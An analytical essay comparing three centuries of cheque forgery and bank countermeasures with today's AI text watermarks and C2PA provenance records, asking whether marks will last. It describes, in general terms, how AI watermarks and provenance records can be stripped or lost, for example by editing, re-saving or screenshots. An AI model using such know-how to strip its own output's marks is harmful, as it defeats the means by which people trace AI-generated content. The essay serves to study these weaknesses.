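# Does the history of cheque forgery predict how long AI watermarks will last?

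## The argument from the cheque and the terms it needs

A cheque is a written order by which an account holder tells a bank to pay somebody a stated sum. Cheques are worth forging because they move money, so over about three centuries banks have protected them with printed and numbered forms, special paper, machine-readable ink and eventually checks against the banks' own records. Companies that make generative AI have recently begun adding safeguards that look similar. They put hidden statistical patterns, called watermarks, into the text and pictures their systems produce, and they attach signed records of origin to files. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required them to mark such output in machine-readable form, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, according to the European Commission's guide to the *Code of Practice on Transparency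 of AI-Generated Content*.

The history of cheque forgery doesn't clearly predict how long AI watermarks will last, because it supports both a pessimistic reading, in which forgers got past every safeguard, and an optimistic one, in which people still pay by cheque.

### How a cheque gets paid, and how criminals abuse it

The account holder who writes and signs the cheque is the drawer. The drawer gives it to the payee, who deposits it at the payee's own bank, the collecting bank. The collecting bank asks the drawer's bank, the paying bank, for the money, and the paying bank must decide whether to pay. In British law, section 73 of the *Bills of Exchange Act 1882* defines a cheque as a bill of exchange "drawn on a banker payable on demand". Section 3 defines a bill of exchange as an unconditional written order from one person to another, signed by the person giving it.

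The paper cheque no longer travels to the paying bank. Under Pay.UK's *Image Clearing System Principles* (2026), the collecting bank sends an electronic image, the paying bank answers "Pay" or "Not Pay", and the payee has the money by the end of the next working day. If a customer pays the cheque in through a banking app, nobody at either bank needs to handle it. The paying bank has to decide without whatever the feel of the paper might have revealed.

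Criminals attack cheques in three ways, which differ in how much of the cheque is genuine. The trade body UK Finance counts them separately in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). A counterfeit is a fake cheque on non-bank paper. An alteration is a genuine cheque on which the criminal has changed the payee or the amount. UK Finance uses "forgery" more narrowly than everyday usage, to mean filling in a stolen blank cheque and forging the signature.

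| Crime | Form | Signature | Payee and amount | Cases in 2025 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | false | false | false | 139 | £0.5m |
| Alteration | genuine | genuine | changed | 292 | £1.9m |
| Misuse of a genuine form | genuine | false | false | 364 | £1.7m |

Paper that is hard to imitate helps against counterfeits, and ink that is hard to remove helps against alteration, but neither helps when a chequebook is stolen, because the thief has genuine cheques. Total losses of £4.1 million were the lowest UK Finance has ever reported, and banks stopped 96% of attempted cheque fraud before anyone lost money. That percentage measures the whole system, so we can't tell from it how much the paper contributed.

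### Two kinds of AI mark

An AI watermark is a hidden pattern in generated text, images, audio or video that a detector can find. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. Where several next words would do about equally well, a secret number called the detector key helps settle which one the model picks. Somebody who holds the key can later estimate how likely it is that a passage came from that model. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) contrasts the watermark in the company's Claude models, which readers cannot see, with those on banknotes, which are visible to the naked eye. Anyone can hold a banknote up to the light, but a reader of watermarked text depends on whoever runs the detector. Anthropic currently offers its text detector only to regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies, and to some business customers, according to its *How Claude marks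 AI-generated content*.

A provenance record is digitally signed information attached to a file about where the file came from. The main standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), appears to users as Content Credentials. The signature exposes any later tampering with the file or the record, and anyone with a suitable tool can read the record without a secret key. But C2PA concedes that people can remove the record, and re-saving the file or taking a screenshot may be enough to lose it. A valid record also does not prove that what a picture shows is true. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, compares the record to the nutrition label on food.

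People often call both text watermarks and provenance records "watermarks". Claire Leibowicz of the nonprofit Partnership on AI complained about this in MIT Technology Review's *Why watermarking AI-generated content won’t guarantee trust online* (2023), since provenance relies on cryptographic signatures and hides nothing. Using one word for both also obscures how they fail. Editing gradually weakens a text watermark, while a provenance record is lost all at once.

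### The argument in five steps

Stated strictly, the argument from the cheque runs as follows.

1. Forgers in time copied or evaded every security feature that banks put on the cheque.
2. The cheque stayed usable because banks added checks against records.
3. AI marks are like the cheque's features in the respects that produced steps 1 and 2.
4. So somebody will defeat any single AI mark.
5. And marking will last only as part of a checking system.

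A security feature is a property of the object, such as its paper or ink. A record check compares the object with its issuer's records, so it does not depend on how the object looks. For example, banks sell a service called positive pay, in which the drawer sends the bank a list of the cheques it has issued and the bank queries any presented cheque that does not match the list.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate conclusions that rest on different evidence. Step 4, the prediction of defeat, comes from the history of copying. Step 5, the claim about checking, comes from an explanation of why the cheque survived. If a historian showed that nobody ever beat some cheque feature, and that banks dropped it because it cost too much, the prediction of defeat would lose much of its support, but the claim about checking would be unaffected.

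One can also be true while the other is false. If a company built a watermark that nobody could strip or forge, Step 4 would be false, but something beyond the mark might still be necessary. Similarly, in the 364 British cases of misused genuine forms, the printed features were intact, and the bank needed some other way of knowing that the drawer had not issued the cheque. A perfect text watermark would also have a gap. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

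Banknotes suggest the reverse case. Counterfeiters copy them and shops do not look up each note in a register, yet the money still works. *The problem with counterfeit people* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces a passage in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett took encouragement from this. Dennett thought society had kept counterfeit money "merely in the nuisance category" for most people, and that AI needed a watermark system like the EURion constellation, the pattern of small rings on banknotes that many copiers detect and will not reproduce. If AI marks followed the same course as banknotes, somebody would defeat each one but marking would last even without a record check, so step 4 would be true and step 5 false.

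Step 5 could also be trivially true. Nobody can see an AI watermark, so it is useless without a detector. If a detector counts as a "checking system", then marking obviously needs one, and three centuries of cheques add nothing to the argument. The claim is worth arguing about only if the check uses something besides the mark in question, such as a second mark of a different kind or logging, where the provider keeps its outputs, or fingerprints of them, for later comparison. Even then the claim is modest, because "only as part of a checking system" leaves open that marking fails with a checking system too.

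Advisers to European regulators reached a conclusion close to step 5 without relying on the cheque analogy. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, hold that in most cases no single technique now meets the AI Act's requirements of effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability. Companies that sign the voluntary code therefore promise to mark most media with at least signed metadata and a watermark, and to provide a detector for each. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Logging, the closest digital equivalent of the bank's record check, is optional and is not sufficient by itself under the code. The code does not endorse step 4 either, since it allows a single technique to qualify later if its maker can prove that it performs as well.

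The argument depends most on step 3, which makes two claims about how AI marks resemble cheques. The first is that AI marks are exposed to copying as cheques were, because marked objects pass through the hands of people who gain by faking them while copying tools keep improving. The second is that AI marks can be checked against records as cheques can, which works for cheques because the issuer knows what it issued and the bank must decide before the money leaves. AI marks could resemble cheques in one of these ways and not the other.

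The philosopher Nate Sharadin (2023) imagines a law requiring all homemade currency to carry a label that identifies it as homemade, in a world where the labels come off easily and leave no trace. Nobody could then trust an unlabelled note. A cheat there wants to remove the label from a suspect note, whereas someone cheating with a cheque wants it to have the security features of a trusted one. AI watermarks mostly work like Sharadin's labels, so stripping, the obvious attack on them, has no close counterpart among the three cheque crimes.

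### Four meanings of "durable"

Whether AI marks will last depends on a word that people use in at least four ways.

In the strictest sense, a mark is durable only if nobody can defeat it, so a single successful forgery shows that it isn't. The printed cheque form is not durable in this sense, because the 139 counterfeits in UK Finance's figures were made to look exactly like genuine cheques and caused losses.

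A mark can also be durable because defeating it takes more money, skill or effort than most people will put in. Take Five to Stop Fraud's *Cheque Scam* advises drawers to rule a line through the unused spaces on a cheque and to write in ballpoint or permanent ink. These precautions may not stop an expert, but the line takes about a second to draw and stops an opportunist from squeezing in an extra word.

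The cheque as an institution outlives each of its marks. NatWest Group's *Cheque, 1659-60* describes a handwritten slip from February 1660, one of the oldest surviving cheques in Britain, which a customer drew on the scriveners Morris & Clayton. It predates printed cheque forms, security ink and image clearing, yet people still use cheques, and NatWest Group thinks today's differ very little from this one. Cheques have survived, but NatWest Group also notes that they have lost their central place in payments.

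The fourth sense is whether anyone can still read the mark on an old item years later. The same slip is still readable, but it is dated 16 February 1659, and a reader who does not know that the English year then began on 25 March will place it a year too early. Digital marks need more outside help, because a watermark becomes unreadable once its detector or key is gone. Under the code of practice, a company that replaces a detector must make sure the new one reads the old marks, and a company that abandons its own detector without a replacement must give it to the authorities. For provenance records, C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification relies on trusted time-stamps, which let software keep validating a signature indefinitely.

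The AI industry uses "durable" in a way that fits none of these senses neatly. The NSA and its partners describe "Durable Content Credentials" as provenance records backed by a watermark and a fingerprint, so that software can find the record again after somebody has stripped it from the file. The reasoning resembles step 5. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* acknowledges that signed metadata is easy to strip and that people can copy or fake a watermark, then combines the techniques so that each covers another's weakness. This makes an attack harder, though each part can still be beaten.

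Step 4, read literally, denies durability only in the strictest sense. It would be true if a researcher could defeat a watermark in a laboratory, even if nearly everyone else found it too much trouble, but it would then have little practical importance. Step 5 is about the institution. Legibility is independent of both durability and the institution, because a record that anyone can strip in a second may still be readable in thirty years on the copies that nobody stripped.

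### The published comparison with banknotes

The nearest published version of the argument concerns paper money. In the Lawfare article *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) liken text watermarks to the physical ones in currency and warn that such marks can be quite cheap to circumvent, "such as when high-quality photocopiers became available." The historical comparison takes up two sentences. They draw the rest of their case from computer security, and they advise lawmakers to avoid choices about AI safety mechanisms that would be hard to reverse.

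So they assert something like step 4, in the economic sense of durability, but not step 5. They do suggest that watermarking could learn from the online services that check whether a digital certificate is still valid. Anthropic's watermark is a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, and its safety rests on a secret key, not on a secret algorithm as they assume. Their worry that exposure would discredit every mark already issued applies to a leaked key with little change.

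Their most useful contribution to the comparison may be a rule they borrow from security engineering, "no silent failure", which requires that the owner of a defence be able to tell when somebody breaches it. Cheques meet this rule fairly well. A drawer who reads a bank statement sees that money has gone and complains, which is partly how UK Finance can report 795 cases for 2025. Stripping the watermark from an essay removes no money and often leaves no victim who would notice, so a comparable count of failures is unlikely to exist for AI watermarks.

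The photocopier is a less clear-cut example than it seems, because a copier cannot make a paper watermark. It reproduces what is on the surface of a sheet, while a watermark is a variation in the sheet's thickness that shows when light passes through it. Where a photocopied note passed as real, the person who took it had probably not held it up to the light, and that failure to check contributed at least as much to the fraud as the copier did.

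## Did better copying defeat each safeguard on the cheque?

The argument's first step is that forgers eventually copied or evaded every security feature on the cheque. Better tools help a counterfeiter copy a bank's printed form, but a burglar can evade its security features without them by stealing a blank form. If such thefts caused most of the losses, we can learn little from the cheque's history about how improving technology will affect AI watermarks.

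### Letters, printed forms and scrollwork

The first European banks would not accept written payment orders. *The Evolution of the Check as a Means of Payment* (Quinn and Roberds, 2008) explains that medieval bankers feared fraud, so payer and payee both went to the bank and the payer gave the order aloud. Venice let non-residents pay by cheque in 1421, then banned cheques in 1526.

London's goldsmith-bankers were more trusting. Hoare's *Banking tech through the ages* describes a cheque of 1676 written as a letter, in which Will Hale asks his "loving friend" Richard Hoare to pay the bearer £54 10s 10d. Barclays' *From the archives* shows a similar early slip whose only protection was personal acquaintance with the bearer. A few drawers added a wax seal, as on the three handwritten cheques of 1699, 1700 and 1729 in Spink's *Trio of 16th-17th Century British Cheques*. A forger had to imitate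 the drawer's handwriting well enough to fool a banker who knew it. That may have worked well as a safeguard while a banker had few customers, but nobody seems to have counted the forgeries that succeeded.

On 24 October 1717 the Bank of England's directors told an official to ask customers who still drew on their accounts by handwritten note to use "cheques" instead, so some customers must already have been using them. Histories usually date the printed cheque to that year, as does *Heritage*, a timeline by the payments company Pay.UK, but it may be older. The word then meant a form with a counterfoil, the part kept as a record when the form was cut away. Most dictionaries trace "cheque" to this counterfoil, which served as a check against forgery.

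By December 1765, customers did not have to collect each numbered form in person, contrary to another common story. The Bank would give forms to a known servant who brought the customer's bank book and signed for them. An officer then wrote "the number" of the cheques in the bank book, which could mean their serial numbers or how many there were. The practice may have been stricter in 1717, but either way the Bank tried to control who got blank forms.

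Printed cheque forms were meant to stop counterfeits. In *The English Manual Of Banking*, written in the 1870s, Arthur Crump explains that anyone can write on plain paper, but a forger can get a printed form only by stealing or forging one. Other banks were slow to follow the Bank of England. According to NatWest Group, Vere, Glyn & Hallifax issued the next printed form in the 1750s. Crump says Child & Co. was the last bank to adopt them, some years before he wrote. Plain-paper cheques remained legal throughout, so a forger could still use plain paper wherever a banker would pay on it.

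From the mid-1700s, printers also put the bank's name on the form and engraved swirling designs down the left side, which Barclays describes as an attempt to prevent counterfeiting. Copying these designs by hand took an engraver's skill. In 1811 the Commercial Bank of Scotland began printing the customer's name as well, which tied each blank cheque to one account.

It is hard to say how long these safeguards worked, because cheques were not yet a very attractive target. According to a Bank of England history of its notes, banks had no real system for clearing cheques at a distance, so people used notes far more widely than cheques until the nineteenth century. A criminal who could engrave a plate therefore had more reason to forge notes.

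By the early twentieth century, photographic copying could defeat both the signature and the private marks on a cheque. *Disputed Handwriting* (Lavay, 1909), a manual for American banks and businesses, describes gangs that obtained a signed cheque and reproduced it by photolithography, printing from a photographic image. They traced over the photographed signature in ink and filled in whatever amount they liked. Some merchants relied on a private mark, such as a dot or an apparent slip of the pen, known only to the merchant and the teller. The camera copied the mark whether or not the forger had noticed it.

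Numbers gave limited protection because a forger could copy them with a pen. Lavay describes a gang that bought two drafts (orders that one bank draws on another) from the same bank, one for about $1,500 and one for ten dollars or less. They altered the small draft into a duplicate of the large one, including its number, and cashed it in New York. Then they took the genuine large draft back to the bank that had sold it and asked for a refund.

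### Cheque books and stolen blanks

In 1830 the Bank of England began issuing cheque forms in books of 50, 100 and 200 instead of as loose sheets. Hoare's claims to have issued the first perforated cheque with a stub, on 5 July 1864. These changes were mainly conveniences, but they helped a little against the misuse of genuine forms, because the stub gave the drawer a record of what he had written and a gap in the book showed that a form was missing.

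They also put up to 200 genuine forms in a customer's desk. Lavay reports that forgers commissioned safe-breakers, who took a percentage, to steal a sheet of blank cheques and a few cancelled ones, from which the forger traced the signature. Lavay advised anyone whose safe had been broken open to count the blank cheques, warn the banks if any were missing and switch to a different style of cheque immediately.

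Nobody in this scheme copied the form. Finer engraving may even have made things slightly worse, because a stolen form is more convincing if forms are hard to fake.

English drawers had a better answer to theft than scrollwork, and it needed no special printing. If they drew two parallel lines across a cheque, a bank would pay it only into a bank account and not over the counter. Bankers' Magazine's *The Bank Cheque*, which the Christchurch *Star* reprinted in March 1912, explains that a thief could forge an endorsement to himself, but the account would then lead investigators to him. The lines are easy to copy, but copying them gains a thief nothing. Crossing a cheque is an instruction to the bank, so it falls outside the argument's first step.

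### Paper that reacts to bleach

Nineteenth-century inventors worked mostly on preventing alteration, especially "raising", which means increasing the amount on a genuine cheque. Ordinary writing ink contained iron compounds, and a forger could remove its colour with acid or chloride of lime, a bleaching powder, while leaving the signature untouched. Safety paper was meant to show that someone had applied such a chemical.

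*Wood Paper and Safety Paper* (Carvalho, 1904) lists more than forty processes dated between 1817 and 1895, some for banknotes and other documents. Many used a ferrocyanide, then called prussiate of potash. In one version, the paper also held an iron compound that would not dissolve in water. If a forger applied a weak acid, it released the iron, which combined with the ferrocyanide to leave a stain of Prussian blue. Another recipe combined an iodide with starch. Bleach freed the iodine, which turned the starch almost black. Other inventors sandwiched a coloured layer between white ones, so that scraping exposed the colour.

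Forgers responded by repairing the damage. An 1892 banking manual by John Duryea, quoted in Office Museum's *Early Check Machines*, describes how a forger removed the writing with chloride of lime, wrote in the new amount, restored the tint with crayon or watercolour, and ran the cheque through smoothing rollers. Lavay describes professional forgers doing the same work with a fine camel-hair brush and concludes that no bank safety paper protected against them.

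Carvalho is nearly as harsh, saying that most of the processes on his list had become obsolete because they failed. In 1904 only three chemical papers were still on sale, apart from those printed with designs in fugitive colours. But Carvalho had invented safety papers too, which gave him a reason to criticise competing ones. He also says that mechanical devices had taken over much of the work, so forgers may not have caused all of the decline.

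*The Bank Cheque* takes almost the opposite view. It calls safety paper the greatest discouragement to amateurs who doctored cheques, and says that professional forgery had declined. It then praises a paper, made by a secret process since 1871, whose tint could not be restored "by any known process" once removed. That passage reads like an advertisement, and Duryea and Lavay both describe forgers restoring tints. The claim about amateurs is easier to believe, because a clerk who wanted to add a nought to a cheque probably had neither a camel-hair brush nor the skill to use one on a delicate tint.

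The article more openly describes the flaws of the cheaper alternative, a reactive tint printed on ordinary paper. These tints failed for reasons unrelated to forgers. A tint sensitive enough to work also reacted to moisture, so a damp hand could make a genuine cheque look altered. Many tints soon oxidised and stopped reacting. Sensitive ink also smudged on the press, so printers who wanted a handsome cheque sometimes left out the ingredient that made it sensitive.

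Safety paper reacts to bleach, so even a perfect version could not stop the many forgers who erased nothing and only added ink, for example to change "six" to "sixty". Lavay reproduces an interview in which a detective for the American Bankers' Association invited the interviewer to write a cheque for any sum, then changed it from $200 to $500 in under two minutes. Duryea explains how to turn "Two" into "Five" by changing the T to an F, the w to "iv" and the o to an e. Carvalho blames careless writing for at least 90 per cent of successful raisings. He gives no source for the figure, but his main point doesn't depend on it, since no paper can stop a forger from adding a word in a space that the drawer left blank.

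Inventors kept developing new safety papers. *Safety paper* (Smith, 1928), a patent filed in 1924 for the Todd Company, a maker of cheque-protecting machines in Rochester, New York, describes a cheque with the word "Void" hidden all over it. The printer breaks up the letters into small dots of pale reactive ink and camouflages them with one or more patterns of permanent dots. Ink eradicator darkens the reactive dots, and "Void" appears. This is harder for a forger to repair than a plain tint, because he must make a word disappear as well as match a colour. But like the older papers, it doesn't stop him from changing "six" to "sixty", because he can add the letters without erasing anything.

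### Punching the amount into the paper

A forger could bleach out an amount written in ink, but not one punched through the paper as holes. In 1869, Max Berolzheimer of New York patented a machine for punching holes in cheques, though the Early Office Museum, an online collection, does not know whether anyone ever sold it. The cheques the museum has seen with the amount punched out date from 1887 to 1910, apart from one from 1871 and one from 1873.

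Punched holes are easy to fill, though. The detective in Lavay's book demonstrated this on a cheque that a machine had perforated with "$300$". He punched discs from the edge of the cheque, so that the paper matched, and pressed them into the holes that formed the top of the 3. Then he punched new holes to make it a 5. Glue on the back would hold the plugs, and trimming the cheque would tidy the edge. He explained that a forger could also turn "$600$" into "$6000$" by plugging the closing dollar sign, punching a nought in its place and adding a new dollar sign after it.

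Duryea already knew of cases in 1892, when by his account punches were just "coming rapidly into use", so banks had confidence in them for only a few years. In the Seaver fraud, Lavay's main example, a swindler bought a $12 draft from the Bank of Woodland in California, which had written it on chemical safety paper and perforated it in two places. He raised it to $12,000, and another bank paid.

G. W. Todd, the company's founder, first assembled the Todd machine in 1899, though the museum also lists an 1896 model of the company's Protectograph, so the date may be slightly off. The machine embossed a line such as "Not over fifteen dollars" on the cheque and pressed ink into the paper as it did so. A forger could still raise the amount up to that limit, for example by changing four dollars to fourteen.

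A later Protectograph, from 1913, closed that gap by writing the exact amount in words. It cut each word into shreds and forced ink through them under pressure, in two colours. The manufacturer claimed that any attempt at alteration would destroy the cheque. This was a sales claim, but a plausible one, because a forger would have to remove ink from torn fibres and leave them looking untouched, which is harder than plugging a hole in an otherwise clean sheet. The museum has seen cheques with shredded words or numerals dated as late as 1938, and London Museum's *Cheque writer* records a Protectograph from about 1925 in its collection. Neither museum reports that forgers learned to alter the shredded amounts, which may mean that nobody did or that nobody recorded it.

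Most drawers never bought a machine to protect their cheques. The Early Office Museum looked through old cheques for sale on eBay and found that comparatively few non-government cheques from the late nineteenth century had any mechanical protection. Collectors' listings are a poor sample, but they suggest that a forger with a well-protected cheque could usually find a less protected one instead.

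### Scanners and laser printers

The strongest evidence that better copying defeated the cheque's safeguards comes from the United States in the early 1990s. Frank Abagnale, a convicted forger who by then gave seminars for a document-security company, compared past and present forgery in The Christian Science Monitor's *Check Fraud Grows, but Banks and Printers Battle Back* in November 1993. Twenty-five years earlier, he said, a four-colour press cost $250,000 and making a plate took twelve weeks. By 1993, making a plate took twelve minutes. A year later, the same newspaper's *Banks and Business Search for New Ways To Fight Check Fraud* put the price of suitable software and equipment at a few thousand dollars.

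In one method, the counterfeiter paid an employee to lend him a payroll cheque, scanned it in seconds, and found matching paper. He changed the name and amount on a computer but kept the real account number. He then cashed the forged cheques at the company's bank or at grocery stores that accepted payroll cheques.

This technique also got round most of the defences against alteration, including those developed over a century of chemical work to prevent erasure. A counterfeiter prints the amount he wants on a new sheet, so he has no ink to bleach and no holes to plug.

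Counterfeiting cases rose from 537,000 in 1991 to more than a million in 1993, according to the American Bankers Association. Banks' losses from cheque fraud rose from $568 million to $815 million over the same period, but these include crimes that don't involve copying, such as kiting, which means writing cheques against money that has not yet cleared. Cheaper equipment was not the only possible cause of the increase, and one executive blamed the poor economy. A consultant also warned that reliable figures were very difficult to get. Still, the rise in counterfeiting as the tools became cheap is roughly what the argument would predict.

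Printers responded with features designed to defeat copiers, including a background that reveals the word "void" on a copy. They usually print the word in dots of one size and the background in dots of another, so that both look the same shade of grey to the eye. A copier reproduces the large dots and loses the small ones, which makes the word stand out. Printers seem to have reused Smith's hidden warning here, since several patents for "protected documents" that the Burroughs Corporation obtained in the early 1980s cite it. Cheques soon also carried paper watermarks, holograms and microprinting too small for a copier to reproduce.

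The "void" background exposes a copied cheque, but Abagnale noted that forgers could also design and print their own. A counterfeit with a plain background drawn on a computer will never show the warning, and a teller will notice that the "void" background is missing only if she knows that the company's real cheques have one.

Cost was a further problem. Abagnale reckoned that security measures could add two cents to a cheque that cost three cents to produce. Americans were writing about 50 billion cheques a year, so protecting all of them at that price would have cost $1 billion, more than the banks were losing. (An executive who sold anti-fraud software put the losses of other businesses at $11 billion. On that estimate the features look like a bargain, though mostly for people other than the banks.)

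Thomas Gazda, a document security consultant, doubted that anyone would look at the security features. A cheque could carry as many as fifteen, but a teller with a queue had no time to examine them. Lavay had heard the same complaint more than eighty years earlier, when New York's clearing house handled about 200,000 cheques a day.

### How much of the failure was copying?

Better copying defeated the printed form, the scrollwork and the private mark, first with cameras and later with scanners. Forgers also defeated tinted paper, but they did it by repainting a few square centimetres by hand, which depended little on new technology and may not count as copying.

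Much of the remaining fraud evaded the safeguards. Forgers changed "six" to "sixty" in the space that the drawer had left, and burglars stole blank cheques. In the most striking case in Lavay's book, a swindler laid a cheque for $1,000 on top of one for $70 from the same bank, cut through both together with scissors, and glued "seventy" from one to "thousand" from the other. The edges fitted perfectly, and the bank's cashier passed the cheque for $70,000. Every piece of it was genuine, so a test of its paper, printing or signature would have found nothing wrong except the join.

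The claim that better copying defeated every safeguard is therefore mostly right, but overstated. These accounts contain no evidence that anybody beat the shredding Protectograph, and the printed tints often failed by themselves. The evidence better supports the claim that each feature made one crime harder and left the others about as easy as before. Criminals may have moved from one crime to the next as features improved, but nobody seems to have kept the figures that would settle this.

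Some safeguards stayed in use after forgers learned to defeat them. Printed forms and patterned backgrounds are still standard, partly because most would-be forgers are not experts. Gazda complained that security features worked only against people without the "gumption" for fraud, but such people may well be the majority. The law could also encourage drawers to keep imperfect protections. By Lavay's account, New York's highest court treated a drawer's failure to use the most effective protection as evidence of negligence, so a drawer had reason to buy even a device that experts could beat.

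Whether a forgery succeeded also depended on who had to be fooled. Lavay writes in one chapter that erasures seldom escape a skilled examination, and in another that the most skilful eye cannot detect them. The first claim is more plausible, since a forger only had to satisfy a busy teller. Lavay thought that a raised cheque was bound to be discovered once it went back to the depositor, but too late to stop the swindler from getting away with the money. The paper may have held evidence of the fraud, but nobody examined it before the bank paid.

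The evidence for all of this is patchy. Lavay complains that banks would not hint at their losses for fear of frightening people, and that some preferred to absorb a loss rather than let it become known. The man with the scissors repaid the money without publicity. *The Bank Cheque* reports that the Bank of England once prosecuted 142 people in a single year over forgeries, but does not separate cheques from banknotes. Most of the witnesses also had something to sell or someone to please. Carvalho had his own papers to sell, Abagnale's employer sold secure cheques, and Lavay dedicated his book to the American Bankers' Association. Successful forgeries, such as the $12 draft that became $12,000, were also more likely to be recorded than the cases where a clerk saw a tinted cheque and decided not to alter it.

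In the table, "how long it held" is the time from a feature's introduction to the earliest report in these sources that forgers had defeated it. They may have succeeded well before that.

| Safeguard | Crime it was aimed at | How it worked | What criminals did | How long it held | Still in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting and acquaintance, 1600s | All three | The banker knew the customer's hand, and often the bearer | Imitated the handwriting | Unknown | Signature yes, acquaintance rarely |
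| Printed forms, by 1717 | Counterfeit | Blanks were hard to obtain | Stole blanks; photographed forms | Unknown; beaten by 1909 | Yes |
| Bank names and scrollwork, mid-1700s | Counterfeit | Engraving took skill to copy | Photographed it, later scanned it | Up to 150 years, with few early attacks | Yes, as patterned backgrounds |
| Cheque books, 1830 | Misuse of a genuine form, partly | Missing leaves left a gap | Stole leaves along with old cheques to trace | Unknown; beaten by 1909 | Yes |
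| Chemical papers and tints, from 1817 | Alteration | Bleach or acid changed the colour | Repainted the tint, or added words without erasing | Unclear; beaten by 1892 | Yes, in later versions |
| Punched amounts, from about 1870 | Alteration | Holes replaced ink | Plugged holes with discs from the margin | About 20 years, or 5 from wider use | No |
| Inked embossing and shredding, from 1899 | Alteration | Ink went into crushed or torn fibres | Could raise amounts below a "not over" limit; no report of altered shredding | No recorded defeat of shredding | Rarely |
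| "Void" backgrounds and microprinting, late 1900s | Counterfeit | Copiers lost or exposed fine detail | Could design a new cheque instead of copying | Unclear | Yes |

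## How banks came to check cheques against records

London bankers were consulting their records before they had any printed forms. A cheque is an order to pay from an account, and a banker could hardly obey it without looking at the account. Step 2 of the argument says that the cheque stayed usable because banks added checks against records, which wrongly suggests that banks turned to their records only after forgers had beaten the paper. The later changes were in how much the records contained and how quickly a bank could use them.

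### What the paying bank could compare

Chest of Books' *Rules To Guide Paying Tellers*, a chapter from an old American banking manual, tells the teller to consider whether the signature and body of the cheque are genuine, whether the drawer has enough money, and whether the person presenting the cheque has a right to it. The teller can check the drawer's balance in the ledger, but this stops a forger only if he happens to ask for more than the account holds.

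Banks compared the signature on a cheque with a specimen the customer had supplied. This was a check against a record, but a weak one, because the specimen stayed the same for years and every cheque the customer signed carried a copy that a forger could trace. The comparison also covered only the signature, so it could not detect a forger raising the amount on a cheque the customer had signed.

The counterfoil was a better record because it described one particular cheque, and a careful drawer noted the date, payee and amount on it. But once banks issued forms in books, the counterfoil stayed with the customer, so the bank couldn't check it before paying. The drawer compared his counterfoils with the paid cheques afterwards, when a forger might have had the money for weeks. According to the manual, drawers rely on the bank to find forgeries because they do not see their cheques before payment.

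### One cheque's trip through the clearing house

Banks set up the London clearing house to save their clerks walking, not to catch bad cheques. Clerks used to go round the City every day, presenting cheques at one bank after another. Around 1770 they began meeting to swap them instead, at first in a tavern by most accounts, and then in a rented room. Each bank added up what it owed the others and what they owed it, and paid only the difference. Crump found no sign that people used cheques to any great extent before 1780, so the clearing house began on a small scale.

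Suppose a nineteenth-century grocer accepts a £20 cheque from a customer who banks elsewhere. Five sets of people handle it.

1. The grocer can judge whether the customer is who he says he is and whether the writing looks tampered with. He has no specimen signature and no idea what is in the account.
2. The grocer's bank, the collecting bank, can check that its customer is the payee and look for clumsy alterations. It can't recognise the drawer's signature either.
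3. At the clearing house, clerks sort the cheque into the paying bank's pile and add up the totals. They could notice a forgery only by accident.
4. The paying bank compares the signature with its specimen and the amount in words with the amount in figures. It also looks at the date, the balance and any instruction from the drawer to stop the cheque.
5. The drawer compares the paid cheque with the counterfoil.

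The paying bank decided whether to refuse a cheque. It sent refused cheques back through the clearing house, which is probably why people credit the clearing house with checking them. The drawer knew most about what the cheque should say but was the last to look at it.

### Who bears the loss

The paying bank had a strong reason to check cheques carefully, under a legal rule older than the clearing house. In *Price v Neal* (1762), a forger had drawn two bills of exchange for £40 each on John Price, in the name of a man called Sutton. Price paid both to Edward Neal, who had bought them honestly. When Price discovered the forgery, he sued Neal for the money and lost. Lord Mansfield held that Price should have satisfied himself about Sutton's handwriting before he paid, and that Neal had no duty to inquire. Price wasn't a banker, but the reasoning applies well to banks, since the paying bank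 has the drawer's specimen signature and the payee doesn't.

American courts were similarly strict about altered cheques. The manual on Chest of Books describes an employer who left a post-dated cheque with his bookkeeper to cash for wages on the day it fell due. The bookkeeper changed the date to two days earlier, drew the money and disappeared. The bank argued that the bookkeeper could have waited two days and robbed his employer anyway. The court still made the bank bear the loss, because the bank had paid an altered cheque.

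Mansfield's rule survives in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law that American states have adopted. A bank generally can't charge a customer for a cheque the customer didn't sign, and it usually can't recover the money from an honest person who gave value for the cheque. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN Reports Check Fraud Amounting to $688 Million Over Six Month Period*, the paying bank usually bears the loss on counterfeits and forged signatures, and the collecting bank usually bears it on altered cheques. The collecting bank also usually bears the loss if a thief forges the payee's endorsement, because it dealt with the thief.

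American customers can lose this protection if they don't read their statements and report forgeries reasonably promptly. If they haven't reported a forgery within a year, they lose the claim even if the bank was careless. A bank's contract may also put the loss on a business that turned down positive pay.

In Britain, the Bills of Exchange Act makes a forged signature "wholly inoperative", so the bank has no order to pay and can't debit the account. But a customer writing a cheque must take care not to make it easy to alter. In a case that reached the House of Lords in 1918, a clerk got a partner in his firm to sign a cheque for £2, with the amount in words left blank and space around the figure. The clerk changed it to £120, and the firm had to bear the loss. Customers have no general duty under English law to check their statements, though. English courts have also weakened Mansfield's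 rule between the bank and the person it pays. In 1974 the High Court held that a bank does not vouch for a forged cheque merely by honouring it, which makes it easier for the bank to reclaim the money.

These rules put most of the cost of a missed forgery on banks, so banks had a reason to pay for better checking. The rules also gave customers less reason to check, which matters for the recent American figures.

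### Numbers in magnetic ink

By 1950 the main problem with cheques was their number. Bank of America was gaining about 23,000 cheque accounts a month, and its branches had to close by two in the afternoon so that staff could finish the bookkeeping. The bank hired the Stanford Research Institute to automate the work, and the two unveiled a machine in 1955. It led to the line of oddly shaped characters still printed along the foot of a cheque, which identify the bank, the account and usually the individual cheque. Printers used ink containing iron oxide so that a machine could magnetise the characters and read them even under stamps or scribbles.

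Magnetic ink did little to stop forgers. It might have exposed a counterfeiter who used ordinary ink, but suppliers sold magnetic toner for office printers, and a machine can read a number printed in magnetic ink just as easily when the number is false.

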